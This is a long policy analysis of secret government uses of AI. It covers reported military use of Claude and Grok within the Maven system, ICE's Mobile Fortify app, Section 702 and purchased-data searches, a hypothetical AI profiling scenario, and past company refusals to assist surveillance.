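The exemptions themselves are public, unlike the secret reading of Section 215. Anyone can read M-25-21 and learn that intelligence agencies use AI without listing it publicly. This is close to the openly agreed secrecy that Thompson defended, and voters who dislike it can complain without waiting for a leak.

On the other reading, lawmakers have only declined to decide, so they haven't approved anything in particular. An exemption removes a duty without granting a power. A city that exempts its airport from a noise ordinance has accepted some noise, but it hasn't approved a new runway. Likewise, a legislature that excuses an agency from listing its AI systems has accepted some secrecy, but it hasn't approved every system the agency might keep off the list.

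The reasons officials gave mostly support this second reading. The EU's lawmakers said that national security belongs to the member states, so they were leaving the question to national governments and parliaments. In the United States, OMB said that other policies govern national security systems. The main one was a framework that the executive wrote and then rescinded, and its replacement may be partly or wholly secret. Even if each body can reasonably defer to another, it is possible that no legislature will ever decide whether an intelligence agency should use AI for a particular purpose.

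A defender of the agencies could reply that using AI is an ordinary exercise of powers they already have. This is a good answer when AI does an authorized job faster, such as translating a foreign official's intercepted emails, but a weaker one when AI lets an agency do something legislators didn't have in mind. An exemption from a rule on AI doesn't establish which of these the agency is doing.

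Both readings assume too much about OMB's exclusion of national security systems, because no legislature wrote it; the executive exempted itself from its own safeguards. Congress could have objected and didn't, but it had even less occasion to vote on this exclusion than on the renewals of Section 215.

Several critics want Congress to decide more of this. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, credits NSPM-11 with prohibiting unlawful domestic surveillance. But in his half of the assessment with Horowitz, he notes that the memorandum doesn't settle who has the authority to decide what counts as unlawful. He thinks Congress should set that limit by statute. Tillipman would also leave such questions to Congress and the courts.

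The exemptions are therefore reasonable evidence that lawmakers accepted more secrecy and fewer outside checks for intelligence agencies, but they don't do much to show that lawmakers approved any particular use of AI. An exemption alone can't place a secret use at step 2 on the four-step scale of authorization, because that step requires a public law that covers the activity. An exemption also doesn't oblige a company to sell its model without conditions. In the United States, that demand comes from Hegseth's January memo and NSPM-11, and Congress didn't vote on either.

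## What is known about undisclosed government uses of AI?

Most of the known undisclosed uses of AI became public through leaks, a lawsuit or the government's dispute with Anthropic. Some were classified, so officials could not lawfully describe them in public. Voters can't look up a classified use, so the reply to the legitimacy objection depends mainly on what legislators knew about it. Other uses were only unannounced, so officials were free to describe them and journalists could request the records. Anyone who learns of an unannounced use can check whether a public law allows it.

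| Use | Secrecy | How the public learned | What Congress knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven targeting system in a 2019 raid | Classified | A journalist's book, March 2026 | No public account |
| Claude in the capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Classified | Anonymous sources, six weeks later | Leaders heard about the raid afterward; no public sign that AI came up |
| Claude in the strikes on Iran, from February 2026 | Classified | Anonymous sources within days, then testimony | Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they lacked details |
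| Grok in the Maven system, 2026 | Classified | A court filing, June 2026 | No public account |
| Eight companies' AI on classified networks | Agreements announced, uses classified | A press release, May 2026 | No meaningful details by July, according to one senator |
| Mobile Fortify, from May 2025 | Unannounced | Leaked emails, June 2025 | Three House members asked about it after the leak |

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

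According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began offering Claude to the Defense Department in 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company, and started working with the Department directly in 2025. The companies were open about the partnership. In a February 2026 statement, Amodei said that defense and other national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. So voters could learn that these agencies had Claude and roughly what they used it for, but they couldn't learn about particular operations.

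On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir (carried by To Vima, 2026). Two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) said the military had used Claude during the raid itself, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic said it could not discuss any operation.

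These leaks came during the contract negotiations, which the sources may have wanted to influence. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that this suggested the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of AI, then repeated the complaint on a podcast, according to Fortune (2026). In explaining why he distrusted the company, he also revealed a little about a classified operation to the public.

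Congress received no advance notice of the raid or the software. Jacobson (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a longstanding practice, supported by federal law, of telling eight top lawmakers, known as the Gang of Eight, about such operations beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration called members of Congress immediately afterward, according to The Washington Times (2026). He explained that the mission had depended on conditions that officials checked night after night, and the White House feared leaks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Rubio, Hegseth and the CIA director briefed the Gang of Eight two days after the raid. No public account indicates whether anyone mentioned Claude.

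If Claude only summarized documents, a defender of the administration could reasonably say that Congress doesn't expect a briefing on software any more than on radios. That argument would be less reasonable if Claude had helped decide whom to attack, because knowing this might have changed some legislators' view of the operation.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used the model anyway for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed the model's use.

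The US military ran Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines satellite images and other intelligence to generate targets, match them with weapons and assess the damage. The system helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

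Accounts conflict on Claude's part in choosing those targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped people operate Maven's other components and did not recommend targets. In testimony included in Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, Michael later told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to target an adversary's military infrastructure, and that the Pentagon was avoiding the prohibited uses. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the Journal's phrase "target identification," unless the Pentagon distinguishes between identifying a target and attacking it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing how analysts used the system.

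Senior legislators couldn't tell either whether a person approved every strike. In early March, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough to say. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted much more information and said he would push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always made the decision to use a weapon. The Pentagon may well have told Congress too little, but Rogers' answer shows that some legislators also chose not to ask.

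More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth that month, according to Asia Times (2026), after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. They asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Later reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

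Officials confirmed the military's use of AI in stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, first said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools." The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then told the Senate in March that the military's use of Claude in Iran was "active right now," as Kelly recounted at the subcommittee hearing.

The public learned of the military's use of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centers. On June 15, the Justice Department asked the court to consider the military's need for that data center. It attached a sworn statement from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that Grok was already in use within Maven, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes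 against Iran* (2026). The government revealed this use because it helped its side of the lawsuit. Stanley said Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and he praised Grok for making operations more efficient. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

The public waited much longer, through two presidential elections, to learn of Maven's early use in combat. According to Just Security, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson revealed in March 2026 that the military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State.

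### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hours later, it added an eighth, Oracle (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies' technology is for "lawful operational use" on networks that handle secret and more highly classified information. It mentions combining data and helping soldiers make decisions but does not describe any limits in the contracts.

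The Pentagon announced the agreements itself, so people could object to these companies working on classified networks without waiting for a leak. But the public learns little about what agencies will do with AI from an announcement that they will use it in secret.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, wrote to Hegseth on July 6, two months after the announcement. She said the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details. Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI to analyze bulk data about Americans or to select Americans for surveillance. She requested answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. Warren is a critic of the administration, and officials may have briefed other members in secret.

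### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration officers identify people by photographing their faces or scanning their fingerprints. The app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software compares it with about 200 million images in government records. The app then displays any match, along with details such as the person's name, nationality and date of birth, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. The government normally used the underlying system on people entering or leaving the country, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it on people inside the United States.

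ICE started using its facial recognition app on May 20, 2025, according to the public *AI Use Case Inventory* kept by its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The public found out the next month from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked internal emails. Three Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee later wrote to DHS to ask what legal basis ICE had for using the app away from the border. Their letter cited 404 Media's coverage, according to the outlet's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*, so members of the committee that oversees DHS were relying on a leak to ask their questions.

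The Department added the app to its public inventory in January 2026, after ICE had been using it for eight months. Testing, the impact assessment and an appeals process were still unfinished. OMB had given agencies until April 3 to complete such safeguards for high-impact systems or stop using the systems. In July, months after that deadline, the Department published an update that filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update also showed that ICE had been using an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

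Two staff members of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) say Congress never approved this use of face recognition. Nathan Freed Wessler said so to 404 Media when the story broke. Kia Hamadanchy told House Democrats in June 2026 that the program "has never been authorized by Congress" and that officers had reportedly used it more than 200,000 times (*Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*, 2026). The ACLU campaigns against the app, so this is one side's view. Illinois and Chicago similarly argue in a lawsuit that the app exceeds the powers Congress gave the Department to collect biometric data, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*.

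The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that CBP developed the facial recognition app during Biden's presidency for agents near the southern border, and that Congress has since given ICE an additional $75 billion. The Department calls the app "a lawful law-enforcement tool" in the article. It would be a stretch to infer from the funding that Congress had approved scanning faces on city streets. A defender could treat the money as approval of tougher enforcement, including better tools, but a legislator could vote for more officers without expecting them to scan faces this way.

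Because ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, isn't classified, its opponents don't have to guess what it does. Representative Bennie Thompson introduced a bill in January 2026 to confine it to ports of entry, though Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* expected the bill to die in committee. In June, Cox (2026) used public records requests to reveal plans to give a related app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies (*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). This doesn't mean that voters approved Mobile Fortify when ICE introduced it, but they can now argue about it and ask a court to decide whether it is legal.

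### Americans' data in classified programs

No public source shows how far agencies use language models on Americans' data in classified programs. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). This is a clear public commitment, and officials would be hurt politically if someone showed it to be false. But Parnell was speaking for one side in the dispute with Anthropic, and he did not define mass surveillance.

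The definition matters because the Pentagon buys personal data from brokers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) says the Pentagon doesn't count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance and has not revealed their scale. Press reports have exposed some of them. In 2020, Motherboard reported that Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. In 2021, The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency was receiving location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Both reports predate the military's use of Claude, and neither shows that anyone later ran a language model on the data.

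The same uncertainty applies to messages collected under Section 702. Hamadanchy urged Congress to ask, before renewing the law, how agencies use AI on those messages. Some members may already know the answer from classified briefings, but they couldn't share it with voters.

In the documented cases, the public usually found out after the government had started using the AI, and often by accident. This supports the reply on one point. Officials announced the May agreements, but the other uses became public through a leak, a lawsuit, an author's research or public pressure over a war. Members of the responsible committees often knew little more than newspaper readers.

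The cases do not establish that illegal or unapproved surveillance took place. The known classified operations were military attacks abroad. Mobile Fortify involves domestic surveillance, but it isn't classified, and whether Congress authorized it is disputed. None of these cases is a confirmed example of either use that Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The lack of a confirmed example is weak evidence that no such program exists, since the public learned of Grok's role in Maven only because of a lawsuit over gas turbines.

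## Does existing law authorize AI analysis of data the government already holds?

American surveillance law mostly controls how the government gets information. FISA determines when an agency may intercept a message, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, determines when it needs a warrant. Once an agency lawfully holds the data, far fewer rules apply, and Congress doesn't seem to have written any specifically for analyzing it with AI models.

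Legislators had little reason to forbid large-scale analysis when it was so slow that no agency could afford to do it. When Congress passed FISA in 1978, somebody had to listen to each recorded call, so an agency could not learn much about millions of people even if it had the tapes. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical rather than legal.

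A few laws apply to data that agencies already hold. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by protesting. But it allows records that are relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity, and agencies can exempt classified files from some of the act's other rules, including people's right to see their own records.

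The executive treats permission to collect data as including permission to analyze it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and publishes yearly figures on their surveillance. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) calls a search "a basic analytic step" and notes that searching collects no additional data. The strength of that argument depends on how the agency got the data.

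### Searching Section 702 messages for Americans

If a Section 702 target has exchanged emails with someone in Chicago, an analyst can later search the collected data for that person's name, email address or phone number and read the results, without a judge approving the individual search. Officials call this a "U.S. person query," and critics call it a backdoor search.

Since 2018, Congress has required agencies to conduct these searches under procedures approved by the FISA Court and to record each search term that identifies an American. Analysts generally need specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence. A 2024 law requires FBI employees to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching for information about an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. At the NSA, lawyers must approve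 an American's identifier before analysts use it to search the contents of messages.

ODNI gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms about Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Terms about Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the FBI's total for 2022 at 119,383 search terms. The FBI's years run from December to November, and one person may account for several terms. The number of Americans whose messages are in the databases would be more informative, but the NSA has refused to estimate it.

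The FBI has often broken the rules. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites an April 2022 FISA Court opinion that documented more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Compliance has since improved. The Justice Department's inspector general put it at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. At that rate, about 100 of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in the latest year would have been improper. But in an April press release, Wyden (2026) said that "sensitive" searches, which concern journalists and political and religious organizations, had more than tripled in a year and that the FBI refused to explain why.

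These totals may also leave out some searches. After searching for a foreign target, an FBI agent could use a dropdown menu to narrow the results to one participant in the conversations, who might be American. The agent could then read that American's messages without entering a search for that person. On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court reportedly decided that narrowing results this way was itself a search for the American. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection.

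Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, says the FBI, CIA and NSA did not log these searches, so nobody could audit them or include them in the yearly count. In Reason's milder account, the Justice Department decided that narrowing should count as a separate search, and the FBI now records it. Wyden told colleagues in the spring that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. The New York Times later reported that the administration was appealing.

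Outsiders can't settle this because the opinion is still secret. The law gave the government until September 13 to declassify it or publish a summary, and the government did neither. On November 24, EPIC sued for its release. Wyden has warned that several administrations have relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. Sources quoted in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) say that is a different classified opinion.

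AI raises the same problem as the ruling on filters. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, the model can find someone whose messages never use the word "protest," without anyone entering that person's name. The analyst hasn't searched for an American if that requires typing in an American's identifier, but may well have if it means pulling up a particular American's messages, as the court reportedly held. Congress hasn't said which definition applies to AI, and if the court has, its answer is classified.

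Judges also disagree about whether ordinary searches are constitutional. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that searching for an American's messages raises a Fourth Amendment question separate from the one raised by the original collection. A trial judge in Brooklyn, LaShann DeArcy Hall, then ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant (Roth, *FBI's warrantless 'backdoor' searches ruled unconstitutional*), but she still allowed the evidence. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that requiring a separate warrant for "information we already collected" would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

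### Where Section 702 stands in December 2026

In early December 2026, Congress still hadn't renewed Section 702, and the surveillance was continuing under the court's March order. The rules on searching apply as long as that order is in force. In April, the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until April 2029 and have FBI attorneys approve searches for information about Americans. But the House attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

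Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted Congress to act soon because communications companies might otherwise refuse to comply. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current order expires in March 2027.

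Some members of Congress want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiators had not settled this by November 18. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects a "very different 702" if Congress waits until his party takes control in January, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Trump has said he opposes a renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill. None of this has yet produced a warrant requirement or a rule on AI.

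### Data the government buys

The rules are weaker for data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States*, in June 2026, the Court extended that requirement to much shorter periods, since even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. According to Just Security, agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to hand over records, so they don't think they need a warrant to buy similar records from a broker.

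Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history.

The main limit on what intelligence agencies do with such data is a policy framework the executive issued in 2024. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, but each agency decides which data is sensitive, based on factors such as whether a dataset has a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information. The agency also chooses the protections, such as restricting access or requiring written approval. The framework doesn't automatically treat location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court has twice found such data revealing enough to need a warrant.

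Unlike an advertiser, the government can put someone on a watchlist or deny them a visa, and it has intelligence files to combine with the data it buys. A defender of the purchases could argue that it would be strange to forbid the government to buy what any advertiser can buy. These differences weaken that argument, though it is reasonable for a single dataset.

AI makes combining data much easier. Older software linked records by a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Language models can link records without one, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Models can also infer people's politics from writing that doesn't mention politics. An analyst could therefore start with an opinion and ask for everyone who seems to hold it.

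### Data gathered abroad under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect communications abroad in bulk, without choosing a target first. Under its SOMALGET program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Americans' communications end up in such collections because Americans call foreigners and data often travels through other countries. No court supervises the collection or the later analysis.

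The executive's own rules give Americans some protection. Agencies normally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing to keep it for an authorized intelligence purpose. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1," and a reader who wants the name has to request it. Agencies also limit the purposes of searches. The FBI has detailed rules for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, but no comparable rules for this data, which it can search for any "valid purpose" as long as it follows the law.

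Just Security argues that language models weaken all of these protections. A model could write thousands of justifications for keeping data, more than any official could seriously review before signing. It could also work out who "USP1" is from the details in several reports, without anyone making a request. It could read everyone's messages to answer a general question, so nobody would have to search for a particular American.

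AI could also protect privacy. An agency could have a model remove Americans' messages before an analyst sees them, or it could log every document the model used. But no law requires these measures, and the government hasn't disclosed whether any agency uses them.

### A hypothetical example: profiling a million phone owners

Suppose an intelligence agency within the Defense Department buys a year of location records for a million phones in the United States. It says it is looking for people in contact with a foreign terrorist group. The agency identifies each phone's owner, adds the owners' public social media posts and its own files to the location records, and has a language model write a profile of each person. Like the NSA, it holds messages collected under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333.

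| Step | Legal authority | Who must approve | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the location records | Executive Order 12333 and the agency's procedures; no warrant, on the executive's reading of *Carpenter* | Agency officials, who also decide whether the data is "sensitive" | The intelligence committees, if the agency judges the purchase reportable |
| Identify the owners and add public posts | The same order and procedures | Nobody outside the agency | Probably nobody outside the agency |
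| Add files gathered abroad | The same order and procedures | Nobody outside the agency | Probably nobody outside the agency |
| Add Section 702 messages | Procedures approved by the FISA Court | Agency lawyers, for each American identifier used to search message contents | The Justice Department, which reviews the approvals; the public sees a yearly total |
| Have a model write the profiles | Executive Order 12333 and NSPM-11; no statute on AI | Depends on an AI policy with no known public version | The intelligence committees, if the agency judges the project reportable |

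The agency would have the most trouble with the Section 702 messages. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used only 7,724 search terms associated with Americans in 2025, and this project would need at least a million. The agency would also need specific facts suggesting that each search would find foreign intelligence, and the fact that someone owns a phone would not be enough. It could leave these messages out, or it could have the model read the whole database and sort the messages by person, which might be legal, depending on how the court defines a search.

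The other steps need no approval from outside the executive. The Privacy Act might stop the agency from recording who went to protests, unless it could show that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. But the people in the profiles could hardly sue over files they didn't know about.

Older software could already have turned the location records into maps of people's routines. The model would mainly be used to read the posts and files and write a judgment about each person. The invented figures below illustrate the difference in labor.

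| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per profile | 4 hours | 1 minute |
| Total working time | 4 million hours, or 2,000 analysts for a year | About 17 hours, with 1,000 copies running at once |
| Total cost | $300 million, at $150,000 per analyst | $100,000, at 10 cents per profile |

Even at 100 times the price, the model would cost only a thirtieth as much as the analysts. An agency that wanted 2,000 more analysts would have to ask Congress for the money, and a committee member would probably ask what they were for. But the agency might be able to pay $100,000 for the model from its existing budget.

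Checking the profiles would take longer than writing them. If an analyst spent only five minutes on each, the review would take about 42 people a year. The agency would probably check only the people the model flagged as dangerous, but most of those flags could be wrong. Suppose 100 of the million owners are in contact with terrorists, and the model classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would flag 99 of the 100, along with almost 10,000 innocent people.

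### What does Congress's silence permit?

On one view, the executive may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. If the police lawfully seize a diary, they don't need a second warrant to reread it or to run it through better software. An agency still needs some legal basis for its work, but Executive Order 12333 directs agencies to analyze intelligence as well as collect it. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that when Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where he may share that power with Congress. If legislators dislike how the president uses the power, they can pass a law.

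This view is strongest for ordinary Section 702 searches. Congress knew about them, regulated them in 2018 and 2024, and declined to require a warrant, though the 2024 House vote on requiring one was a tie. The claim that Congress never authorized these searches is therefore weak. Congress was closer to silent on purchased data. The House passed a bill to restrict purchases in 2024, but the Senate never took it up, and that is hard to read as approval.

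On the other view, a permission doesn't cover a practice that was impossible when it was given. A library that lets visitors take notes hasn't obviously agreed to let one of them copy the whole collection overnight. *Carpenter* partly supports this view. The Supreme Court refused to extend the rule from *Smith v. Maryland* to detailed location histories because they reveal much more than a list of dialed numbers. Judge Lynch likewise wanted unmistakable language from Congress before he would accept the telephone program.

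Taken too far, this argument would imply that agencies needed a new vote to replace filing cabinets with databases. Pozen's question of whether the missing detail could have changed people's minds helps here too. Legislators who let an agency collect foreign messages would hardly have objected to translation software, but many might have objected to profiles of a million Americans, which low-cost analysis makes possible.

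The permissive view is probably the better guide to what courts will let an agency do, at least with purchased data, but it is much less convincing as an account of what voters' representatives have approved. The imaginary agency's lawyers could honestly call its purchase lawful, since the Supreme Court's rulings concerned records that the government had compelled companies to hand over. But they could not point to a vote in which Congress approved profiling every phone owner.

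An "any lawful use" clause does not distinguish uses that Congress approved from uses it never considered, and it leaves open who decides what is lawful. Agencies used the search filters until the FISA Court reportedly found that they had been searching for Americans without following the rules. A company that had agreed to support any lawful use would have had little way of knowing about the violations before that ruling, and it still could not read the opinion in early December 2026.

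## What happened when companies refused to help secret surveillance?

The best-known refusals by American phone and technology companies stopped very little surveillance. The government usually found another supplier or won in court. Some refusals, however, brought in judges who would not otherwise have been involved.

| Company | What the government wanted | Authority | What the company did | What followed |
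|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, after 2001 | Customers' call records | The president's order, without a court order | Reportedly declined | The NSA got records from other carriers |
| An unnamed carrier, 2005 to 2006 | More of the call records it was already supplying | The president's order | Asked for a court order | The FISA Court issued one in secret, and the collection continued |
| Yahoo, 2007 to 2008 | Customers' messages, without individual warrants | Directives under a 2007 statute | Challenged them in the FISA Court | Yahoo lost and complied |
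| Microsoft, 2025 | Cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit | A commercial contract | Disabled the services | The unit had apparently moved the data already |

### How companies resist

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein gave that name to the companies that stand between the government and people's data. Scholars had mostly worried that such companies would help the government too readily, since it can persuade a few large firms more easily than millions of users. Western Union, for example, gave intelligence agencies copies of all international cables during the Second World War and continued for another thirty years without any legal basis, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

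Rozenshtein argues that these companies also restrain surveillance. They can refuse to help voluntarily, fight the government's orders in court, and campaign for new laws. They can also design products that are hard to spy on, as Apple did when it encrypted the iPhone so strongly that even Apple could not read a locked one. Some believe in privacy, and most have a financial reason to look as if they do, because American companies lost foreign customers after Snowden's leak.

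When a company insists on a court order, a judge has a chance to refuse, and when it publicizes what the government is doing, Congress gets information the executive might have withheld. In 2016, for example, Microsoft sued over orders that forbade it, often indefinitely, to tell customers that the government had demanded their data. The customers could hardly have sued themselves, since they didn't know about the demands. Microsoft dropped the case after the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017.

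Still, companies usually comply. Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement in the first half of 2017 and handed over at least some information in more than 80% of cases.

### Qwest and the call records

The phone companies' help with President Bush's surveillance program was voluntary at first. A leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general describes two companies that contacted the agency within weeks of the September 11 attacks and asked, "what can we do to help?" After Bush signed his first order, NSA staff visited companies and told them they could decline. The agency followed up with letters, sending 147 by the end of 2006. The first ones stated that the president had authorized the assistance and that the attorney general agreed it was legal. Three companies signed up within days, which gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and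 out of the United States.

Other companies hesitated, mostly over legal risk. One internet provider asked the attorney general to certify that the program was lawful, but ultimately did not take part because it feared liability. Another company wanted advice from outside lawyers, so the NSA dropped its request rather than share the secret with more people. Even a company that helped could struggle to check its legal position. The NSA kept one provider's letters at its own offices because nobody at the company had the clearance to store them.

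In early 2002 the NSA asked a firm the draft calls "Company E" for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The chief executive agreed in February, but after talks that ran into 2003, the company's general counsel decided against providing them. The draft doesn't name the company, but it may well have been Qwest, a Denver phone company that served much of the West.

Qwest's refusal became public in May 2006, when USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the records of tens of millions of Americans but Qwest had not. People who knew about the talks told reporters that Qwest had asked the NSA to seek the FISA Court's approval, and that the agency refused because the court might not agree.

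USA Today later withdrew part of its story because it could not confirm that Verizon or BellSouth had contracted to provide bulk records, according to CBS News' *USA Today Revisits, Slightly Revises, Telephone Database Story*. But the ACLU's *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006) noted that 19 members of Congress had confirmed the database existed, and that five of them said AT&T had taken part. So the popular account, in which Qwest alone refused the NSA and every other carrier complied, is too simple.

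In May 2006, a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, said Nacchio had refused an NSA request made after the September 11 attacks because officials had no court order and showed no interest in getting one (Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*). But in court papers unsealed in 2007, Nacchio dated the NSA's proposal to a meeting on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the attacks (the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*). He also alleged that the government then denied Qwest contracts because he had refused (ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*).

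In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading, for selling shares while he knew that Qwest's finances were worse than investors thought. In his defense, he wanted to show that he had expected secret government contracts to help the company. The trial judge ruled this irrelevant. On appeal, the judges held that an insider who can't disclose important information must not trade, in a passage quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008). The full appeals court upheld the verdict in February 2009, according to the Department of Justice.

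The government disputed the claim of retaliation. Prosecutors produced a document that listed Qwest among the suppliers to the group that won a large NSA computer contract in July 2001, according to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio*. The prosecutors' evidence had problems too. *The Prosecutors' Response to Nacchio*, another post on the same blog, points out that a Qwest executive first said the February meeting was not about big contracts and later said it was about this one. The court papers are so heavily redacted that outsiders can't tell who was right.

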